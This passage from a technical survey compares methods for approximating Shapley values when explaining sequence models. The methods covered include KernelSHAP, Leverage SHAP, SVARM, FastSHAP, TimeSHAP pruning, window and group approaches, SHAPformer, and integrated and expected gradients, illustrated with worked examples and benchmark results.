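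$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{R\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(R\cup\{i\})-v(R\cup\{j\})\bigr].$$

Subtracting the Shapley formula for $j$ from the one for $i$ gives the same expression. The regression and the formula therefore give the same difference between any two players' values and the same total, so they give every player the same value.

The fit itself can be poor. In the three-event network, the kernel weights all six intermediate coalitions equally. With the exact values $(\tfrac14,\tfrac12,\tfrac34)$, the regression overestimates the output for all six by $1/4$ or $1/2$, and no other coefficients with the same total fit better.

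Fitting the regression to all coalitions takes as much computation as enumeration, so KernelSHAP fits it to a sample. For each sampled coalition, it draws a size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(n-s))$ and then draws the members at random. The estimate approaches the exact values as the sample grows, but it is not exactly unbiased.

In the original KernelSHAP, a coalition sampled twice by chance gets double weight, which adds noise. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024) replaces these random weights with deterministic ones. Its best version needed 5–50% fewer coalitions than the SHAP library's implementation to reach the same accuracy.

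Pairing works here as well: for every sampled coalition $S$, the program also evaluates its complement $N\setminus S$. If no interaction has an order above two, the difference between the two outputs satisfies

$$v(S)-v(N\setminus S)=\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-\sum_{i\notin S}\phi_i,$$

because a pair of players on opposite sides contributes to neither output, and its two equal shares cancel on the right. In the three-event network, $v(\{2,3\})-v(\{1\})=1$. Since the three values sum to $3/2$, this means that $\phi_1=1/4$. Likewise, $v(\{1,3\})-v(\{2\})=1/2$ gives $\phi_2=1/2$, and $\phi_3=3/4$ is what remains. In such games, paired KernelSHAP is exact as soon as the sampled pairs determine all the coefficients.

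### Sampling by leverage

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a heuristic. Musco and Witter replace them with leverage scores, a standard measure of how much a regression's fit depends on each data point. Computing these scores normally requires processing every row of the data, which here would mean all $2^n-2$ coalitions. But Musco and Witter prove that in the Shapley regression, a coalition of size $s$ has leverage score $1/\binom ns$.

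Leverage sampling therefore makes every coalition size equally likely, just as the Shapley formula gives every size the same total weight. With 50 players, KernelSHAP draws 23% of its coalitions from sizes 1 and 49, while leverage sampling draws 4% from those sizes.

The resulting method, Leverage SHAP, needs on the order of $n\log n+n/\varepsilon$ evaluations for a fixed chance of failure, and guarantees that

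$$\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\le\varepsilon\gamma\sum_i\phi_i^2.$$

This guarantee is consistent with the impossibility of a relative guarantee because $\gamma$ depends on the game. It is the squared error of the best additive fit divided by the squared size of the part that the fit explains. On four small datasets, Musco and Witter found median values of $\gamma$ between 0.14 and 0.40. In the three-event network it is 3. For a game that gives 1 to a single coalition of 10 out of 20 players and 0 to all others, it is 184,755. For the guarantee to be informative about the values of that game, $\varepsilon$ would have to be so small that $n/\varepsilon$ is over three times the total number of coalitions.

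Musco and Witter tested the method on eight datasets with tree-based models, whose exact Shapley values TreeSHAP can compute. Across the settings where the budget did not cover every coalition, Leverage SHAP had about half the squared error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP. Pairing mattered more than the choice of probabilities. It reduced the squared error by a factor of about four or more in every setting where they varied the sample size.

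### Averages without marginal contributions

Another way to use each evaluation for many players is to split the Shapley value into two averages:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb E\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[v(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ is a random coalition without $i$, drawn with its Shapley weight. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, estimate the two averages separately with a method called SVARM. A single coalition can then update the first average of all its members, and another can update the second average of everyone outside it.

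For this to work, the coalitions must have the right probabilities for every player at once. For the first average, SVARM chooses the coalition size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/s$. A given player belongs to a random coalition of size $s$ with probability $s/n$. The $s$ cancels, so all sizes are equally likely among the coalitions that contain the player, as the Shapley formula requires. The second average uses $1/(n-s)$ in the same way.

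A stratified version keeps separate averages for each coalition size. Every player is either inside or outside a coalition, so each evaluation now updates all $n$ players. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that the variance of SVARM with $B$ evaluations is at most on the order of $\log n/(B-n)$. The corresponding bound for permutation sampling is on the order of $n/B$.

The split has a weakness that these bounds do not show. Suppose an event always adds 0.01 to the output, while the output ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 depending on the other events. One ordering is enough to measure the 0.01 exactly, but SVARM has to estimate it as the difference between two noisy averages. Olsen and Jullum point out that, in the original experiments on explaining individual predictions, SVARM did no better than KernelSHAP without pairing. However, Kolpaczki and colleagues report results close to those of the best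 methods for a version that never draws the same coalition twice.

### Correcting a fitted substitute

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, use sampling to correct the Shapley values of a fitted substitute for its differences from the original model. If $g$ is the substitute's game, linearity gives $\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(g)+\phi_i(v-g)$. The first term is exact, and only the second needs an estimate:

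$$\hat\phi_i=\phi_i(g)+\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\frac{\omega_i(S_k)}{p(S_k)}\bigl[v(S_k)-g(S_k)\bigr].$$

Here $p(S)$ is the probability of drawing coalition $S$, and $\omega_i(S)$ is the weight of $v(S)$ in the Shapley value of player $i$. The closer the substitute $g$ is to the network, the less noise the sampling adds. Even with a bad substitute, the estimate is unbiased as long as $g$ is fitted to different coalitions than those used to correct it. The method therefore splits the sample into ten parts and, for each part, fits a substitute to the other nine and corrects it with that part.

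With a linear substitute, the method is about as accurate as Leverage SHAP. With boosted decision trees and $40n$ evaluations, its squared error across eight datasets was on average 3.4 times lower than with Leverage SHAP, 6.5 times lower than with KernelSHAP and 11 times lower than with permutation sampling. In units of the model's output, the errors were roughly 1.8, 2.5 and 3.3 times lower. The test somewhat favored the method, because the models for the datasets with 30 or more features were random forests, which other trees can easily approximate. With very few evaluations, the trees fit badly and KernelSHAP was more accurate.

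The substitute can be any model whose Shapley values are easy to compute, such as a weighted automaton or a tensor train. The correction would remove the bias that these models have when used alone. It doesn't help with the network that outputs 1 for a single coalition, because the correction is also zero unless the sample includes that coalition.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that for many of these methods, the main part of the squared error depends on only two choices, the substitute and the probabilities for drawing coalitions. This includes KernelSHAP and stratified SVARM, which never fit a separate substitute but have, to a first approximation, the same errors as if they did. For KernelSHAP, the implicit substitute is the additive fit. Their method, EASE, uses a first batch of coalitions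 to learn where a substitute fits badly, and samples more heavily there. It had lower errors than the existing methods for the same number of evaluations.

### Networks trained to predict Shapley values

All the methods so far start again for each new input. Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021), in *FastSHAP*, instead train a second network, the explainer, which takes an input and returns estimates of all its Shapley values in a single forward pass. Training does not require any exact values. Each step draws an input $x$ and a coalition $S$ with KernelSHAP's probabilities, and adjusts the explainer to reduce

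$$\Bigl[v_x(S)-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i(x)\Bigr]^2,$$

where $v_x$ is the game for input $x$. This is the KernelSHAP regression, spread over many inputs. Any gap between the sum of the estimates and the correct total is then divided equally among the players:

$$\hat\phi_i(x)+\frac1n\Bigl(v_x(N)-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_j\hat\phi_j(x)\Bigr).$$

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the method to agents that make sequences of decisions, with the features of the agent's current state as players. They prove that a sufficiently flexible explainer, trained to the best possible fit, gives exact values for every state the agent visits. The explainer can keep training as the agent learns and changes its behavior, whereas sampling would have to start over. For the conditional game, a similar network learns to predict the original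 output from an input with some features hidden. Its best prediction is the average output given the visible features.

In practice, training ends before the explainer fits perfectly, and running it again does not reduce the remaining error. Sampling can reduce that error because the explainer's estimates define an additive substitute, and the correction of Witter and colleagues applies to any substitute.

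*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains time series models using a game whose players are features of named stretches of a signal, such as the waves of a heartbeat. A generator fills in whatever is missing. An explainer trained with the FastSHAP objective was about a thousand times faster than sampling this game. On real recordings, its explanations did well in tests of how closely they reflected the model's behavior. They were less faithful on synthetic signals with little structure to learn from, and the paper kept the sampled version as its reference. The tests used convolutional networks, so they don't show how accurate an explainer would be for a recurrent one.

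## Reducing the number of players by pruning, windows and groups

Merging two players into one halves the number of coalitions. If a sequence of 139 events can be reduced to 14 players, it has 16,384 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all. But merging changes the game, so a merged player's exact Shapley value can differ from the sum of its events' exact Shapley values.

### Pruning old events

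Bento and colleagues' TimeSHAP method assumes that most of a long history has little effect on the current output. It searches for a point in the sequence before which all events can share one Shapley value.

1. Split the sequence just before the last event, and treat the old part and the recent part as two players.
2. Compute the exact Shapley values of both parts from their four coalitions.
3. If the old part's value is within a chosen tolerance of zero, stop. Otherwise, move the split one event earlier and repeat.
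4. Merge the events before the final split into one player, and keep each later event as its own player.

Let $P$ be the old part, $R$ the recent part and $N$ the whole sequence. The value of the old part is

$$\phi_P=\tfrac12\bigl[v(P)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(N)-v(R)\bigr].$$

The outputs $v(\varnothing)$ and $v(N)$ are the same for every split, so each split needs only two new runs. In the 286-event sequence described earlier, with a fraud score of 0.84 and a tolerance of 0.025, the method merged the oldest 277 events and kept nine. Finding that split took 20 runs. The nine events and the merged group make ten players, which have 1,024 coalitions instead of $2^{286}$.

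Computing Shapley values for individual cells requires further grouping. Bento and colleagues give an example with 60 events of 10 features, or 600 cells. Pruning merges the first 53 events. The method then computes event values and feature values separately and selects those above a threshold, here two events and three features. Each of the six cells where a selected event and a selected feature intersect is its own player. The other cells of each selected event form one player, as do the other cells of each selected feature. One more player holds the pruned events, and another holds everything else. The total is $6+2+3+1+1=13$ players, which gives 8,192 coalitions.

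This grouping relies on the important cells lying where an important event crosses an important feature. That condition can fail if, for example, a feature raises the score at one event and lowers it equally at another. The feature's Shapley value may then be near zero, in which case the method would not separate its cells. In one sequence of 47 events and more than 2,000 cells, the method did find a dominant cell, the amount of the current transaction, which accounted for 0.21 of a score of 0.57.

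### The test on bank accounts

Bento and colleagues tested pruning on 1,000 sequences that their GRU-based network had flagged as account takeovers. Each explanation could use up to 32,000 coalitions. In the table, the merged events count as one player.

| Tolerance | Median number of players | Largest number of players | Sequences short enough to solve exactly | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
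| no pruning | 138.5 | 2,187 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.005 | 33 | 2,171 | 27.3% | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 1,132 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 1,130 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 879 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

They chose a tolerance of 0.025 as a compromise between detail and repeatability. At that tolerance, about 40% of sequences still needed sampling, and at least one still had more than a thousand players.

The last column gives the standard deviation of the Shapley values over ten runs, divided by their mean. This measures repeatability rather than error, since a method that returned the same wrong number ten times would have a relative standard deviation of zero. Pruning also changes which players the average covers. An old event with a mean value close to zero can have a very large relative deviation even if its value hardly varies in output units. Pruning removes many such events, so some of the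 fall from 1.71 to 0.98 probably comes from leaving these events out of the average.

"Solved exactly" refers to the game after pruning. The study doesn't compare the pruned game's values with exact values for the original events, which would take $2^{139}$ runs to compute for a typical sequence.

When a network produces an output at every time step, each output defines a separate game. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) adapts TimeSHAP to a GRU of this kind, which estimates a patient's risk of resistant infections throughout their stay in intensive care.

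### What merging does to the values

Unanimity games show exactly how merging changes Shapley values. Suppose an effect of size 1 needs $k$ players, $m of which belong to the same group. Without merging, these $m$ players together get $m/k$. After merging, their group gets $1/g$, where $g$ is the number of groups that contain at least one of the $k$ players, counting an unmerged player as a group of one.

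In the earlier example of a product of three events, merging the first two therefore lowered their combined share from $2/3$ to $1/2$ and raised the third event's share from $1/3$ to $1/2$, although the network and the input had not changed. If an effect needs ten old events and a recent one, merging the old events lowers their combined share from $10/11$ to $1/2$.

If the network has only interactions up to order two, merging players never changes a group's total. With or without merging, a group gets the whole effect of a pair if it contains both players, and half if it contains only one. This is why merging events 1 and 2 in the three-event network gave $3/4$, the sum of their separate values. Merging also preserves the contribution of an interaction of any order if all the players involved are in one group. Grouping therefore changes the totals least when it keeps together the players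 that interact in the network.

If no effect is negative, pruning can hide only old events whose exact values sum to less than twice the tolerance, or less than 0.05 for a tolerance of 0.025. An effect that needs only old events counts in full towards $\phi_P$, and one that needs both old and recent events counts half. The exact values of the old events sum to at most the total of both kinds of effect, which is at most $2\phi_P$.

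### Old events that cancel

This guarantee does not hold when some effects are negative. Suppose a password change adds 0.4 to a fraud score, and a later successful identity check cancels that increase but has no effect by itself. The exact Shapley values are 0.2 for the password change and $-0.2$ for the check, which sum to zero. If both events are old, pruning merges them into one player with a value of zero. That total is correct, but an analyst can't see that the password change raised the score or that the identity check cancelled the increase.

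The search can miss such a pair because it starts at the end of the sequence and stops at the first split where the old part's value is small. It never reaches the split between the password change and the check, where the old part has a value of 0.2. A safer version would continue to the start of the sequence and merge a group of old events only if every earlier split also gave a small value. This takes $2T$ runs, or 572 for the 286-event sequence. Bento and colleagues continued the search past the stopping point for two sequences to plot the results, and found that the old part's value fell steeply as the split moved back.

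The full search amounts to sampling one antithetic pair of orderings. The runs on increasingly long old parts restore the events in the order $1,2,\dots,T$, and the runs on increasingly long recent parts restore them in reverse. When event $t$ moves into the old part, $\phi_P$ changes by the average of the event's marginal contributions in these two orders.

One such pair is exact when no interaction has an order above two, so in that case the full search gives the exact value of every event and no events need to be merged. With higher-order interactions, the search gives only an estimate and can still miss some events that cancel.

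### Windows of time steps

Windows reduce the number of players without assuming that old events matter less. *WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2022) merges neighboring time points and estimates one value for each window with KernelSHAP. One version uses windows of equal length, another uses a sliding window, and a third keeps splitting windows until it meets a stopping condition. For series of 120 hourly steps, merging ten points at a time reduced computing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP on the separate points. With full enumeration, cutting 120 players to 12 would divide the number of coalitions by $2^{108}$, but computing time fell by much less because both methods sample coalitions.

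A window's value does not show which of its steps mattered. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight ways of dividing a series into segments. It gives each step a value using a normalization based on segment length, so the steps' values add up to the segment's value.

*TSHAP* (Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2025) slides a window along the series and treats each position as a game between two players, the window and everything outside it, so it doesn't need to sample coalitions. It calculates the window's value with the formula TimeSHAP uses for the old part, then divides this value by the window's length. Each step gets the average over all windows that contain it. For a series of 200 steps, with windows of 20 steps placed every five steps, TSHAP needs 76 model runs for each background series to evaluate 37 windows. It interpolates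 the values of the windows in between.

These are exact Shapley values of the two-player games, but not of a game in which each time step is a player. If no interaction involves more than two time steps, a window's value is the sum of its steps' exact values, so TSHAP smooths the exact values of the steps. This smoothing spreads part of a single important step's value to its neighbors. A variant tries to correct this by joining consecutive windows with clearly nonzero values into one region and computing a new value for that region.

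Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested the methods on 30 artificial series, each with two stretches of sine wave, and a hand-written rule that classified them by total frequency. They assigned the correct explanation by design rather than computing exact Shapley values. TSHAP had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with this reference and took six seconds for all 30 series. WindowSHAP with a sliding window was equally accurate and took nine seconds. Its similarity was 0.80 with equal windows, which took almost nine minutes, and 0.53 with the splitting method. Fewer than half of the steps that TSHAP marked as relevant were relevant, compared with 95% for the variant with regions.

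Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) used exact Shapley values in *MotionBench-XAI*, though not for recurrent networks. They trained a simple feedforward network, a convolutional network and a Transformer on artificial movement data and divided each sequence into four or five windows, few enough to enumerate every subset of them. The table gives the average correlation with the exact window values on the three data sets without periodic motion.

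| Method | Correlation with exact values |
|---|---|
| TimeSHAP | 0.63–0.65 |
| WindowSHAP, equal windows | 0.50–0.71 |
| WindowSHAP, repeated splitting | 0.29–0.46 |

Each correlation compares only four or five numbers, so one bad estimate can lower it considerably, but the results are still poor for such small games. KernelSHAP, applied directly to the windows, also replaced missing inputs with zeros and reached a correlation of 1.00 on the data set for which Papillon and colleagues discuss it. The errors of TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP must therefore come from how they form their players and estimate their values, rather than from the zeros. The benchmark also sums their values for separate time steps to get window values. This can add error, because with interactions above order two, even exact step values need not sum to the exact window values.

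Windows are also the wrong players for some questions. In periodic motion, every window contains much the same information and so gets about the same Shapley value. On such data, the correlation between one method's estimates and the exact values rose from 0.13 to 0.78 when the players were body joints instead of windows. Part of this rise is probably an artifact, because correlation is unreliable when the exact values are nearly equal.

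### Groups of sensors and variables

*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) lets the user choose whether each player is a time step, a sensor or a group of related sensors. The paper explains a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each sequence forwards and backwards, trained to detect attacks on a water treatment plant. The network's input is ten seconds of 69 features, or 690 cells, from 44 sensors and actuators in six processes. The comparison method estimates a value for every cell with KernelSHAP and then adds these values by device or process.

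Of the 21 attacks the network detected, ShaTS gave the attacked device the largest value in 14, and the summed cell values did so in six. For processes, the numbers were 19 and eight. In an attack on one sensor, ShaTS gave that sensor 92% of the total, compared with 18% from the summed cells. The time ShaTS took stayed nearly constant as the input grew from two steps to 60, because the number of players stayed at 44. KernelSHAP had more cells to explain with every added step and soon exceeded the limit of one second per input.

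These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from grouping itself. KernelSHAP had 3,428 coalitions for 690 cells, or about five per cell, so its values were probably very noisy. For each of the six processes, only 32 coalitions of the other five exist, and the budget of 120 covered all of them, so the process values were exact for the chosen background data. Also, a method that finds the attacked device doesn't necessarily find the correct Shapley values. The network may have detected an attack on one valve through readings from another, and an accurate explanation would then give the larger value to the other valve.

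ShaTS needs someone to define the groups, whereas *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) derives them from the data. It groups variables that depend on each other statistically, then divides each group's time axis wherever the distribution of its values changes. Each player is one group of variables over one stretch of time, and the method samples random orderings of these players. On electricity transformer data, this reduced 896 cells to about 24 players.

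Kim and Park tested GroupSegment-SHAP on bidirectional LSTMs for four data sets. In the largest timing test on the transformer data, it took 0.47 seconds per input, about the same as TSHAP, compared with 0.53 for WindowSHAP and 2.0 for TimeSHAP. To judge the explanations, they replaced the cells each method ranked highest with average values and measured how much the predictions worsened. Predictions worsened most with GroupSegment-SHAP's rankings on all four data sets. Using equal windows instead of data-based ones lowered its score on the transformer data by about 10%, and using separate variables instead of groups lowered it by about 30%.

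The deletion test shows that the network needed the highlighted cells, but it does not measure how close the values were to exact ones. On artificial data with known important regions, the method's average overlap with those regions was 0.40, compared with 0.32 for the next best method. The regions were groups of variables over stretches of time, and Kim and Park acknowledge that this may favor their method. Statistical dependence is also an imperfect guide to which variables to merge, because correlated sensors can have separate effects on the output and unrelated ones can interact strongly inside the network.

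### Training a network to accept missing groups

*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) applies grouping to a Transformer rather than a recurrent network. The model, SHAPformer, forecasts the next week of hourly electricity demand or prices from the past week and from other series such as temperature. Each of the seven past days is one group, and so is each of the six or seven other series, which makes 13 or 14 groups.

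A Transformer combines information from different inputs by taking weighted averages, so it can ignore a missing group if that group's weights are set to zero. During training, SHAPformer hides each group with probability one half, so it learns to forecast from any subset. To explain a forecast, it runs on all 8,192 or 16,384 subsets without substituting values for the missing groups. It then uses the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value that first treats the past week as one player and then divides its share among the seven days.

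Hertel and colleagues compared this with three sampling methods applied to an ordinary Transformer. PermutationSHAP is the SHAP library's version of permutation sampling, and their version of WindowSHAP uses the same groups as SHAPformer. The table gives the seconds per explanation and the average absolute error on the artificial data.

| Method | Artificial data, 14 groups | Demand, 13 groups | Prices, 13 groups | Error |
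|---|---|---|---|---|
| PermutationSHAP | 1,124 | 484 | 789 | 0.056 |
| KernelSHAP | 252 | 137 | 190 | 0.063 |
| WindowSHAP | 7.8 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 0.049 |
| SHAPformer | 21.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.016 |

Most of the speedup over PermutationSHAP comes from grouping. On the demand data, PermutationSHAP needs 4.4 million model evaluations to explain 2,184 separate inputs, and WindowSHAP needs 26,000 to explain 13 groups. SHAPformer is about six times faster than WindowSHAP on this data but was slower on the artificial data, where it had one more group and a larger network.

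The errors are measured against Shapley values of the program that generated the artificial data, estimated by resampling its inputs, not against the exact values of any network. As Papillon and colleagues point out, these reference values may differ from those of a model fitted to the data. SHAPformer computes its own values without sampling error, so its error of 0.016 must have other causes, such as patterns that the network failed to learn. The sampling methods explain a different network and replace missing inputs differently, so even exact values for that network could have a larger error than SHAPformer's.

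SHAPformer took 2 to 13 times as long to train as the other deep learning models. Its forecast errors were about 1% higher than the ordinary Transformer's on two data sets and about 8% lower on the price data. The number of subsets still doubles with each added group. A second week of history, again divided into days, would add seven groups and multiply the number of subsets by 128, so an explanation that now takes 0.6 seconds would take more than a minute.

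Hertel and colleagues suggest training other kinds of models in the same way, by randomly dropping inputs. This could work for a recurrent network, but only if the network is trained this way from the start or retrained. A retrained network is a new function with its own Shapley values, which don't explain the outputs of the original network.

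## Approximations from gradients and backpropagation

Sampling and grouping both require running the network on many altered sequences. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, takes one run and a single backward pass through the sequence to calculate the derivative of the output with respect to every cell of the input. This takes roughly two to three times as much arithmetic as the run alone, regardless of the number of cells, so methods based on it are practical for long sequences. But most of them calculate a different quantity from the Shapley value, and the two are equal only for certain networks.

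### Gradient times input

The simplest method multiplies each input's distance from its baseline by the derivative at the actual input:

$$(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

With a baseline of zero, this is the gradient times the input, which gives the method its name. For a linear network, it equals the exact Shapley value, as Ancona, Öztireli and Gross point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019).

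In the three-event network, every ReLU is active on the input $(1,1,1)$, so a small increase in any event raises the output by the same amount. The method gives $(1,1,1)$, while the exact values are $(\tfrac14,\tfrac12,\tfrac34)$. The method's values add up to 3, twice the real change in the output. The derivative describes the network only very close to the actual input, where no ReLU switches off.

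The method can also give an important input too low a score. The function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, but it is flat at $x=2$, so the derivative there is zero. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) found such saturation in an LSTM that predicts the next word of a text. They multiplied the vectors of the ten preceding words by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In 19 of 20 passages, the prediction hardly changed as $\alpha$ approached 1. After "the shareholders claimed more", the LSTM gave the word "than" a probability of 0.53, but the gradient scores of the four words were all between $-0.003$ and $0.006$, and the score for "more" was slightly negative.

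### Integrated gradients

Their remedy was to average the derivative over the whole way from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the inputs move together from their baseline values to their real ones. The output changes at the rate $\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, so integrating this rate gives $f(x)-f(x')$. Integrated gradients therefore satisfy efficiency, as baseline Shapley values do. In the language model example, the integrated gradients add up to 0.53, and "more" gets 0.66.

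A program replaces the integral with an average over $M$ points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) used 20 to 300 points. Any gap between the sum of the values and $f(x)-f(x')$ comes from this approximation, and using more points reduces it. For a weather window with 336 cells, 50 points give a value for every cell and take about as much arithmetic as 100 to 150 runs of the network, while a single random ordering of the cells takes 337 runs.

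The shares can add up to the correct total without matching the Shapley values. On the straight path, the three-event network receives $(\alpha,\alpha,\alpha)$. Every ReLU is off and all derivatives are 0 while $\alpha$ is below $1/2$; above that, every ReLU is on and all derivatives are 1. Each event therefore gets $1/2$, and the sum is $3/2$, as it should be. But the path never passes through a sequence such as $(1,0,0)$, in which the effect of the first event fades, so the method gives the first event the same share as the last, even though the first matters less.

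### One path instead of many orderings

Each ordering of the players defines a path from the baseline to the input that changes one player at a time, and so follows the edges of a cube. The Shapley value averages the attributions from all $n!$ of these paths, while integrated gradients use only the diagonal path.

The diagonal corresponds to a Shapley value for a different set of players, obtained by splitting each event's change into $k$ equal pieces and making every piece a player. When $k$ is large, almost every ordering of the pieces stays close to the diagonal, because when 30% of all pieces have arrived, so have about 30% of each event's pieces. For smooth functions, the Shapley values of an event's pieces add up to its integrated gradient in the limit of large $k$. Game theorists call this limit the Aumann–Shapley value, and Sarpong and Commey note that its formula for a differentiable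 function is exactly that of integrated gradients.

The function $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$, with a baseline of zero, shows what happens. With whole inputs as players, the output is nonzero only when both are present, so each has a Shapley value of $1/2$. If each input consists of two pieces, the share of $x_1$ rises to $7/12$. Integrated gradients give the limit:

$$\int_0^1 2\alpha\cdot\alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac23,\qquad \int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac13 .$$

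Ancona and colleagues question how well this infinite game fits a model with a limited number of inputs, where one input can have a large effect by itself. For example, a money transfer either happened or did not, so an explanation that treats it as many tiny transfers may not address what people want to know.

### When integrated gradients are exact Shapley values

Let $u_i$ be 0 when player $i$ is at its baseline and 1 when it is at its real value, with the values in between marking points on the way. A function is multilinear if it is linear in each $u_i$ while the others stay fixed. It is then a sum of products,

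$$g(u)=\sum_{A}c_A\prod_{i\in A}u_i .$$

For such functions, integrated gradients equal the baseline Shapley values. On the diagonal, the derivative of the product over $A$ with respect to any of its members is $\alpha^{|A|-1}$, which integrates to $1/|A|$. In the baseline game, the same product is the unanimity game of $A$, so each member again gets $1/|A|$. Both methods are linear, so they also agree on sums of such products. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) proves the result from the Shapley axioms.

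In a weighted automaton, each event contributes one matrix to the product. If that matrix is linear in the event's features, the output is multilinear, and integrated gradients gives the exact Shapley values because its formula is the same integral that gave them earlier.

For other networks, Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ because they use different outputs between the baseline and the full input. Suppose each player is present with probability $q$, independently of the others. The Shapley value depends on the average output over these random coalitions, a function that Guillermo Owen introduced as the multilinear extension of the game. Integrated gradients use the output on a single sequence in which every input has made a fraction $q$ of its full change. In the three-event network with $q=1/2$, the average output over the eight coalitions is $1/2$, but the output on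 $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ is 0.

LSTMs are not multilinear, because their gates multiply functions of the same input. Take one-number events, no biases and no recurrent weights. The first event puts $\sigma(ax_1)\tanh(bx_1)$ into the memory cell, and at the second event the forget gate multiplies this by $\sigma(cx_2)$. For small inputs, $\sigma(u)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac u4$ and $\tanh u\approx u$, so the memory cell contains the term

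$$\tfrac{abc}{16}\,x_1^2x_2 .$$

Integrated gradients give the first event two thirds of this term, while the Shapley value gives it half.

The same thing happens when players are groups. The earlier example with the output $a_1a_2b_1$ becomes $u_a^2u_b$ when both cells of feature $a$ move together. Integrated gradients again give $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$, which are also the sums of the cells' Shapley values for each feature, whereas the features' own Shapley values are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Integrated gradients for cells always add up to those for events or features, so they avoid the inconsistency between levels that Shapley values have.

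### Which of the two values is preferable

The case for integrated gradients rests partly on axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients, which follows a straight path, is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike. They concede that averaging over several paths, as the Shapley value does, satisfies the same axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer four other sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

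Integrated gradients also violate demand monotonicity, which Sundararajan and Najmi list among their axioms. It requires that if raising an input never lowers the output, raising that input never lowers its attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, which a ReLU network can compute. With a zero baseline and the input $(1,3)$, integrated gradients give $(1,0)$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path, while the Shapley values are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. If $x_1$ increases from 1 to 4, the output rises from 1 to 3, but $x_2$ is now the smaller input and integrated gradients give $(0,3)$. The attribution to $x_1$ has fallen from 1 to 0. The baseline Shapley values rise to $(\tfrac32,\tfrac32)$. They always satisfy the axiom, because none of the input's marginal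 contributions becomes smaller.

If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients are proportional to the inputs. This explains why the NP-hardness results do not apply to them. In the bankruptcy game from the hardness proofs, the exact Shapley value of an extra player with weight 1 shows whether a list of numbers with sum $M$ has an equal split. The integrated gradient of that player is always $M/(2M+1)$, which depends only on the sum. It is $4/9$ for both $(1,3)$ and $(2,2)$, while the exact Shapley values are $1/2$ for the first list, which has no equal split, and $1/3$ for the second, which has one.

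Gradient methods also need an output with useful derivatives. If a network gives a yes-or-no output, that output is flat except at the threshold, so its derivatives are all zero or undefined, and we have to explain the score behind the decision instead. According to *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, the same problem arises when a program sorts a continuous input into buckets, because the output becomes a step function of that input. A straight path between two inputs may also have no sensible midpoint, for example if one is a login and the other a transfer.

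### Expected gradients

Integrated gradients require one baseline. Expected gradients, also known as GradientSHAP, average over many:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\Bigl[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Expected gradients average integrated gradients over baselines drawn from $D$, just as interventional Shapley values average baseline Shapley values. They sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output over $D$. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced them as part of a training method that rewards networks for having explanations with chosen properties, such as smoothness. This method needs explanations that are fast to compute.

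Each sample consists of one background sequence, one random point on the path from it to the input, and one gradient. $R$ samples therefore require $R$ gradients for all cells together. The estimate of the expected gradients is unbiased, but with finitely many samples the attributions add up only approximately to the right total, whereas those from random orderings add up exactly. More samples reduce this noise but not the difference between expected gradients and interventional Shapley values.

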